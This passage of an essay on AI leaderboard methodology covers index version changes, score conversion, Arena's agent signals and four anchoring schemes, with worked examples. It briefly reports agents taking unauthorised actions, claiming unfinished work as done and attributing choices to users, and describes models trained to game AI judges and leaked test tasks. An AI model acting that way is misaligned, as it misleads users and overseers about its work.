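| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | −13 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | −16 |

The weakest model lost the most, so adding a constant won't convert one version to the other. A straight line does surprisingly well:

$$\text{September score} \approx 1.23 \times \text{summer score} - 25$$

This line fits all five models to within 1.5 points. Inverting it puts GPT-6 Astra at about 64 on the summer scale, 5 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. The line is based on only five models and shouldn't be trusted far outside their range, but this rough conversion is much better than comparing 59 with 53 directly.

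Version 5, in October, changed more at once. It added three benchmarks, one of them a replacement for an older exam, removed three others and upgraded two more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that open-weights models had fallen "further behind", from 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 to 12 points behind on version 5. Much of that increase comes from changes to the index. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 to 29 points between the two versions, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. If every gap had widened by the same 1.5 to 2 times, a 3-point gap would have grown to between 4 and 6 points. The rest probably comes from the choice of tests, since the open models are furthest behind on two of the new ones. The older version may have hidden a real weakness in the open models, but a reader can't conclude that the weakness grew in October.

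One part of version 5 does have a simple conversion. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 physics questions, and the index now uses only the 40 that remain after removing 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. If a model always solves those 30 and gets a share s of the others right, its score on the full set is

$$\frac{30 + 40s}{70}$$

GPT-6 Astra's 72% on the hard questions would be 84% on the full set, and Claude Opus 5.5's 61% would be 78%. Removing the easy questions widens the gap between the two leaders from 6 points to 11, although neither model's ability has changed.

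The August update was easier to interpret than the June update to GDPval-AA. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the benchmarks, updated one other test and reported the effect on scores. Most models moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7. The June update changed GDPval-AA's reference point, judges and limit on working time at the same time. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 1932 on 9 June, and the new version gave it 1818 a week later. Readers can't tell from those two scores how much of the 114-point difference came from the new reference point.

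Artificial Analysis records its versions and weights in detail, which is more than many leaderboards do, but readers also need the old scores. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who runs an online gallery of model designs, has been keeping them. Raschka (2026) shows version 4.3.2 scores, saved on 24 October, beside those from version 5. On 2 November, 87 of the models in his gallery had pages at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total score on version 5. That's enough to estimate a conversion if the 15 are well spread, but most of the older models had no total score on the new scale.

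### Arena's autumn changes

Arena's agent leaderboard combines several signals from users' sessions. One of them, Steerability, used to measure how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. On 30 September Arena changed Steerability to cover every turn that can be judged, so a model now gets credit for being right the first time.

Suppose that in 100 turns, users correct model A twice and model B 20 times. A fixes one of its two mistakes and B fixes 14 of its 20. Under the old definition, B leads 70% to 50%. If the new score were the share of turns that needed no correction, A would lead 98% to 80%. The example shows why Arena wanted a change, since a careful model had few chances to score under the old definition. Arena's actual formula is more complicated and gives extra weight to repeated corrections.

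The new definition is better for choosing a model, but it measures something different from the old one. Arena kept the name Steerability, so readers may compare scores from August and October as if they were equivalent. Two weeks later, Arena made a similar change to its score for failed commands and renamed it from Bash Recovery to Bash Reliability, which made it clearer that the definition had changed.

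After a change like this, Arena can only rescore the stored sessions, because no conversion table can turn the old scores into new ones. In the example, we can't tell from B's 70% on the old measure how many corrections it needed. Arena promised recalculated scores for both signals.

When Arena launched its agent leaderboard, it explained that recent sessions get more weight. To calculate what a model would have scored in August under the new definition, Arena therefore has to use only the sessions it had by then, with August's weights. Including later sessions would change the August score.

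In November Arena changed its Alignment Index, which was less than six weeks old. The index measures how often agents take unauthorised actions, claim to have finished work they haven't, or attribute choices to users who never made them. Arena had AI judges read whole sessions and drew stricter boundaries for unclear cases. According to Releasebot's copy of the notes, most models' failure rates rose, while the rankings stayed "broadly consistent".

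The change seems justified, since the old method missed failures that users hadn't noticed. But consistent rankings don't make the old and new rates comparable. Suppose agents fail in 10% of sessions, and the old method catches 40% of the failures while the new one catches 80%. The reported rate doubles from 4% to 8%, although the agents haven't changed. If the next generation of agents then has a reported rate of 6%, they have improved, but someone who remembers the 4% will think they have got worse.

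Zhu (2026) found the same problem in *The Price of Intelligence*, which builds an index of AI prices adjusted for model quality, as estimated from benchmark scores. When he left out the benchmarks flagged for possible leaks, the ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998. But the yearly change in the price index moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds the size of the 0.73-point yearly fall he had measured. The trend moved because it depends on the distances between the models' quality estimates, not just their order.

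On 18 November, Arena anchored its agent scores to established models. It also retired the Tool Hallucination signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. The main score is a plain average of the signals, so a model with +20% on four signals and zero on the retired one would have risen from 16% to 20% with no change in performance. Arena made both changes on the same day, so readers can't easily separate their effects, although it also added a button that shows the raw signal scores.

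The documentation was also out of date. In a guide dated the same day, Arena (2026) still told users that a strong new model lowers the other models' scores, an effect the anchoring was meant to prevent. Arena also defined Bash Reliability in the guide once by the new method and once by the old.

### A routine for publishing a reset

What an evaluator can offer readers depends on what has changed:

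| What changed | How to connect old and new scores |
|---|---|
| Only the zero point | Publish the constant |
| The size of the gaps | Publish a formula or table, as FIDE and the College Board did |
| The tasks, but not the ability they test | Estimate a conversion from models that took both versions |
| What the score measures | Score the old records again and give the new score a new name |

With that settled, the evaluator can go through five steps:

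1. Give the reason and the date in advance. The reason should be something outsiders can check, such as "eight of the ten best models score above 95%". Announcing it before anyone knows the new scores also makes it harder to pick the version that favours a customer.
2. Run both versions during an overlap period, on the same models under the same conditions. Ten models spread from the bottom to the top of the scale are a reasonable minimum. This is a bridge study with models in place of pupils. If the judges and the tasks are both changing, the evaluator should change one first and record the effect.
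3. Publish the conversion table with its margin of error. If ten models scatter around the line as much as the five in the table above, a single converted score has a margin of about 2.4 points. The table should stop where the evidence stops, and mark scores like the old SAT's 730 to 800 that the new scale can't tell apart.
4. Recompute the history from individual answers, votes or sessions, using only the data available at each date. Where those records no longer exist, convert the old scores and label them as estimates.
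5. Freeze the old series. The evaluator should leave the last complete list online with its date and version number, and never overwrite it with new results. Links and charts that cite an old score then still lead to it.

The main objection to the overlap is that old models have to run on new tasks, and some are expensive to run or no longer available. But the overlap needs only a sample of models, and the evaluator can plan for it by testing each new leading model on the next version while the current version is still in use. The evaluator can stop running the old version once the new series covers a year or so, because the archive is enough by then.

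A slow routine for changing a benchmark could leave users with a saturated test when models improve quickly, but evaluators can avoid this by planning replacements early. The Substack writer datamager replayed old versions of the Artificial Analysis index from its published benchmark results, then proposed keeping at least three tests that are too hard for the best models, letting no test carry more than 40% of the measurement, and replacing any test that is likely to saturate within six months. The exact numbers are debatable, but rules like these would give an evaluator time for an overlap between the old and new tests.

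It also helps to publish two series, one for choosing a model today and one for following progress. The first can change whenever a better test comes along, but the second should add new tests only by linking them to the old ones. Epoch AI built its index like the second series, and in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the team said it planned to keep the scores of its two fixed models unchanged as it added benchmarks. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, to track capability on "one continuous scale". A series of this kind is better for measuring how far models have come since January than the versioned Intelligence Index, which is more useful for deciding which model to buy.

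## Four anchoring schemes compared on one example

The example is a hypothetical leaderboard that ranks 40 models by how well they write business reports from a client's files. Users send the requests, an AI judge makes 50,000 comparisons a month, and the operator can pay for 1,200 hours of expert time a year. Different numbers would change the size of every effect below.

Each model takes part in 2,500 comparisons a month. We assume an expert needs 20 minutes to compare two reports. Evaluators in the Remote Labor Index took 17.4 minutes per comparison (Mazeika and colleagues), but *GDPval* (2025) reports an average of more than an hour. That would triple the cost of every expert comparison in this example.

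The example follows the ten leading models as a group. At the start, the judge prefers their reports to those of four older models 76% of the time, and experts prefer them 70% of the time.

### Frozen reference models only

The operator freezes the four older models, holds their average score at 1000 and refits all the comparisons every month, which takes no expert time. The leading group scores 1200.

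*JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) describes a working scheme of this kind for translation between Japanese and English. A new model translates 70 passages, and an AI judge compares each translation with those of 20 frozen models. The 1,400 verdicts cost about $7. Each new model's score is fitted separately, so adding another model can't change it. Lin and Lensenmayer treat scores as comparable only if the reference set, the judge's settings and the code are the same, and they give the set a new major version number when new scores are no longer comparable with old ones.

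The scale runs from 0 to 10, and the best reference model already scores 9.94, so newer models have almost no room to score higher. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also the second-best reference model, which could bias the scale if it favours its own translations.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against comparing models only with a reference when there is an alternative, so the example compares all 40 models with each other.

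### Secret tasks with human baselines

The operator writes 100 tasks that a program can grade, such as finding the error in a set of accounts. Each task takes two hours to write, and two professionals then spend three hours each attempting it, so the full set takes 800 expert hours. Replacing 25 tasks a year takes another 200 hours annually. The leading models solve 55% of the tasks, compared with 60% for the professionals.

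That 60% depends on how the operator defines the human baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the better attempt. If one professional solves 60% of the tasks and attempts are independent, the better of two solves 84%. The leading models are then just behind a single professional but far behind the better of two. *TasteVal* also gave each of its 24 experts 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field before starting, a total of 96 to 384 hours.

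*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, estimates how long each task would take a person. It reports no human pass rate, because the result would depend on the financial modellers' experience, their time limit and whether anyone reviewed their work. That's a fair objection to a "human level" line given without details, but an operator can largely address it by stating who the people were and what they were allowed to do.

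### A monthly sample of expert verdicts

A hundred hours a month is enough for 300 verdicts. The operator assigns 270 to randomly drawn comparisons between the leading group and the reference models, and 30 to second opinions. With these verdicts, the operator corrects the judge's win rate from 76% to 70%, which gives the leading group a rating of 1147.

*EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes a stricter design in which two graders judge every comparison and a third settles disagreements. If experts agree 71% of the time, as they did in GDPval, 300 verdicts would cover only about 130 comparisons. For a monthly average, grading more comparisons once each is a better use of those verdicts.

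The choice of correction also matters. Lee and colleagues tried seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough for their Rogan–Gladen correction to improve on the human verdicts alone. The operator in this example uses PPI++, with a judge about as good as the one in the earlier worked example. The group's monthly margin is about 4 percentage points, or 36 rating points. A single model gets only 27 verdicts a month, so reaching a similar margin takes a year.

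### A combination with a yearly audit

The operator keeps the reference models, cuts the secret tasks to 40 and halves the number of monthly verdicts. A fifth of the judge's comparisons use a fixed set of old requests, but only comparisons on current requests count toward the published scores.

Once a year, five leading models also each do 80 jobs that clients have already paid a professional for. Three evaluators each spend 12 minutes per result deciding whether a client would accept it, for a total of 240 hours. The jobs are fairly cheap. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each of 550 finished projects and kept 207 of them, or about $110 per project kept. They publish only ten of their 240 projects.

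| Scheme | Expert hours, first year and later | 95% margin | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 0, then 0 | 15 points for one model | This judge would pick the leading models' reports over the reference models' 76% of the time |
| Secret tasks | 800, then 200 | 10 percentage points | The model solved 55 of 100 tasks, and a professional with three hours solves about 60 |
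| Expert verdicts | 1,200 every year | 36 points for the group each month | Experts prefer the leading models' reports to the reference models' 70% of the time |
| Combination | 1,160, then 920 | 51 points for the group each month, 15 percentage points on tasks, 10 in the audit | All of the above, and a client would accept 24 of the model's 80 reports |

The combination measures each thing less precisely because it divides the same budget.

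### Five troubles

This table gives the leading group's published score after each problem. "Missed" means the scheme's routine steps wouldn't show the operator what had happened. The combination publishes the last three columns, with the wider margins given above.

| What happens | Reference models | Secret tasks | Expert verdicts | Yearly audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1200 | 55% | 1147 | 30% |
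| A fifth of the tasks leak | 1200 | 64%, missed | 1147 | 30% |
| A new judge takes over | 1241, missed | 55% | 1147 | 30% |
| Users send harder requests | 1230, missed | 55%, missed | 1182, missed | 20%, noticed |
| Developers train towards the judge | 1346, missed | 55% | 1147, noticed | 30% |
| Models pass the human baseliners | 1382, cause unclear | 97%, noticed | 1147, misread | 85%, noticed |

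### Anchor tasks leak

Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks leak, and the leading models now solve all 20 but still solve only 44 of the other 80. Their score rises to 64%, and the operator would wrongly report that AI had overtaken the professionals.

A rise of that size is realistic. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), training a model on the questions of six benchmarks raised its average score by 10.8 points. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, which haven't been trained for chat, answered one test question and then wrote out the next four in order, including a typo.

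The operator can check whether a model has trained on the tasks by rewording them. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, tested this on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models scored about 19 percentage points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after adjusting for differences in difficulty. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no gap. Rewording did not detect models that had trained on the paraphrases themselves, but testing with newly written questions did.

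Xiao and Cheng also compared 47 public models, all fairly old now, and found that the rankings on original and reworded questions correlated at 0.997. This supports using the questions to rank models, because a leak that helps every model equally doesn't change their order. But such a leak could still inflate the scores an operator uses to measure how much models have improved.

Once the operator knows which tasks leaked, dropping them gives the correct score of 44 out of 80, or 55%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* proposes counting the leaked tasks as wrong instead, which gives 44%. This removes any reward for training on the test but understates what the models can do.

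### A new judge takes over

Suppose the new judge picks the leading group's reports 80% of the time instead of 76%. The reference scheme's score rises by 41 points, which the operator could easily mistake for progress.

The size and direction of such a shift are hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three AI judges and their successors score the same research proposals. One successor was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, another was possibly stricter, and the third gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Replacing a judge with its successor changed between 37% and 59% of the top 30% of proposals, although rerunning the same judge would have produced part of that change.

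The operator also can't assume that a newer judge is better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found a robust gain in accuracy between only one pair of neighbouring Qwen3 sizes, and none between successive MiniMax releases. Keeping the old judge still leaves some noise. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one version of Claude Sonnet changed 5% of its verdicts when it judged the same answers again, and another changed 15%.

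Re-grading 2,000 stored comparisons would reveal the shift. If one verdict in ten flips, the net change of 80 verdicts is nearly six standard errors. At half a cent per verdict, the check costs $10. Zhang and Yang suggest about 200 trial verdicts before any switch. If the new scores bunch on one value, the operator shouldn't use the new judge. If the order changes, the old answers need rescoring. If only the average moves, converting the scores is enough. Zhang and Yang have tested this rule on only two further pairs of judges.

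*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks for unannounced changes in a hosted judge by having the current judge repeatedly re-grade a fixed set of human-labeled answers. This method caught a silent switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs. Rerunning an ordinary significance test after every new verdict raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

The expert verdicts keep the score at 1147 whatever the judge does, provided that experts grade a new sample after the switch.

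### The users change

If users start sending harder requests, the older reference models handle these worst, so the judge picks the leading group 79% of the time and experts pick it 74% of the time. Both relative scores rise by 30 to 35 points because the leading group is now further ahead of the old models, even though clients would accept only 20% of the leading group's reports, down from 30%.

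The task score stays at 55%, because the tasks no longer resemble the requests. The rise in the expert score is within its margin of error. In the combination, the judge's comparisons on old requests still put the group at 1200, and the 30-point difference between old and current requests exceeds its margin of error of 20 points. The audit could show the fall in acceptance, but the smallest drop it could detect is about 10 percentage points.

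Preferences can change along with requests. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers' and experts' verdicts on the same answers. Switching from one group to the other typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points. That left a ranking of six models unchanged, but Jha calculates that it would almost certainly change the order of 20 models spread over the same range. Three AI judges all agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts. An operator with 40 models should therefore publish who gave the verdicts, and expect models with similar scores to swap places if the graders change.

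### Developers train towards the judge

A judge's slight bias towards confident prose does little harm until developers start training their models to write that way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) draws this distinction between a biased judge and a biased judge whose scores are being optimised. Suppose that after such training the judge prefers the leading group's reports 88% of the time, while experts still prefer them 70% of the time. The reference scheme's score would rise by 146 points without any real improvement in the reports.

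New expert verdicts show the operator that the gap between judge and experts has grown from 6 percentage points to 18, more than chance would explain. The corrected score stays at 1147, whereas reusing the old 6-point correction would give 1263. Adding more judges is only a partial remedy. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) cites evidence that combining several reward models, which score answers during training, reduces this kind of gaming but doesn't eliminate it.

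### Models pass the human baseliners

Suppose the leading models now solve 97% of the secret tasks, and experts who could follow every report would prefer the leading models' reports 90% of the time. But in half of the comparisons, the experts can no longer tell which report is better, so they guess. They therefore pick the leading models' reports 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% of the time, the same as before.

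If the judge can still follow the reports, its win rate rises to 90%. An operator with only the judge and the experts therefore sees almost the same figures as when developers trained towards the judge (88% and 70%), and would wrongly dismiss a large improvement as gaming.

The secret tasks and the audit can show whether models have only learned to please the judge, since such models would still solve 55% of the tasks and have 30% of their reports accepted. If experts who used to agree 71% of the time now guess in half of the comparisons, their agreement falls to about 60%. Collecting 30 second opinions a month would reveal that drop in about three months.

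But the task score soon stops being useful. If the next generation doubles its odds of solving each task, its score rises only from 97% to 98.5%. The operator needs harder tasks with checkable answers and can stop paying for human baselines on the easy ones.

### Which scheme to choose

The combination is the best of the four for tracking progress on a leaderboard, because only it can distinguish real gains from gaming once experts struggle to judge the work. Its wider margins are worth accepting, since a precise score can still be wrong by 146 points.

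An operator with only 100 expert hours a year should keep the reference models, re-grade stored answers whenever the judge changes, and use the hours for the audit, which is enough to cover two models on 80 jobs each. A buyer could do something similar with its own work, as Hong and colleagues did at Epoch AI.

### The case against anchoring

A buyer choosing between two models today mostly needs to know only which is better. The zero point cancels out in that comparison, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend simply reporting the win rates between the models of interest. But a ranking can't show whether either model is good enough to use. If A beats B in 64 of 100 comparisons, but clients would accept only 5% of A's reports and 3% of B's, the sensible choice may be to use neither. The ranking can also be wrong when developers train their models to score well with the judge, so even a buyer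 who cares only about which model is better needs some human verdicts.

A second objection is that a single human anchor suggests a single scale of quality, which may not exist. If 70% of users always prefer brief reports and 30% always prefer thorough ones, every model that writes brief reports leads every model that writes thorough ones by 147 points, and the top ten may include no model that suits the minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) addresses this with a condition from voting theory. The condition is met when no large enough group prefers a model left out of the top of the list to every model included there.

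Separate anchored scores for different kinds of work or users would help, but each score needs its own human verdicts. Splitting the monthly verdicts among three fields widens the margin from 36 points to about 62. Most operators could collect enough verdicts for two or three such scores, which only partly answers this objection.

The third objection is that companies will optimize for a published anchor. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that popular benchmarks reward companies for pursuing the top score and reporting results selectively. But unanchored scores have the same problem, as happened with Meta's arena version of Llama 4 Maverick. The objection is therefore a reason to keep the tasks secret, replace them regularly and use new jobs in each audit.

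Outsiders can't check tasks that are kept secret. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for publishing results question by question. An operator can do much of this by releasing each model's result on every task, with the tasks identified only by code numbers, and publishing the tasks once it stops using them. Until then, readers have to trust the operator about what the tasks contain.

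### A checklist for someone else's leaderboard

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, found weaknesses in nearly every paper and offers a long checklist that also works for existing tests. For a leaderboard, these questions cover most of the ground:

1. What human result supports the score, and how old is it? If there is none, the list shows only which models beat which.
2. What holds the scale in place, and has it changed since the older score you are comparing with?
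3. Which judge gave the verdicts? If it changed, did the operator have both judges grade the same answers?
4. Do qualified people grade a random sample of the current models' answers, with time to check them?
5. If there is a human baseline, how many people took part, how did the operator recruit them, what were their qualifications and how long did they have? *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, asks for all of these, or for a reason why there is no baseline.
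6. Who can see the tasks, and has anyone tested for leaks with reworded or new ones?
7. Is the gap you care about larger than its margin of error, including the error from correcting the judge and linking editions?
8. Can you download the individual verdicts and the old scores?
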